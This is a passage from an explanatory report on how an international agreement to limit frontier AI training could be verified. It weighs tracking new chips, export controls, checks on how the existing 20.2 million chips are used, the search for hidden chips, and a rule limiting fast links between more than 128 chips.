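The case for focusing on chips is that they are scarce and few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think monitors could track new chips into approved data centres and governments could stop production if tracking failed. Barnett agrees that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

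Scher and Thiergart focus mostly on verifying training, but they concede that chip controls might be enough for a while. If the United States kept its lead through strict export controls and very good security around its models, it could regulate its own developers without an international agreement. This approach would depend on other countries not making enough chips of their own, and it would give China no assurance about what American developers were doing.

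The opposing argument starts from the 20.2 million chips already in use. If all of them were as fast as the one in the example, they could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half hours. To make a run of that size take more than a year, an agreement would have to limit each developer to fewer than 7,900 chips and stop developers from combining them. That would shut down most large AI services as well as the forbidden training. Cankaya and colleagues say that the uses of computing power are far more mixed than those of nuclear material, and a chip that answered customers' questions yesterday can start training a model today without being moved.

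For a country under a complete ban on advanced chips, possession alone would be a breach, and a panel could do much of the monitoring. The United States and China already have huge numbers of chips and would want to keep using them, so an agreement between them to limit training would have to include checks on how the chips are used. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. But the checks would cover only known chips, so monitors would have to keep tracking chips even after they had sensors in the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

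The agreement could also make part of the activity visible by banning fast links between more than 128 chips, except at sites that accepted workload checks. An inspector could then find a breach by looking at the cables. The UN's Libya panel similarly treated the arrival of any foreign military aircraft as a breach, whatever the aircraft carried. Like the panel's rule, a cabling rule would catch some innocent activity, such as a large climate simulation, so it would need an exemption procedure. It would also become less useful as developers got better at training over slow connections.
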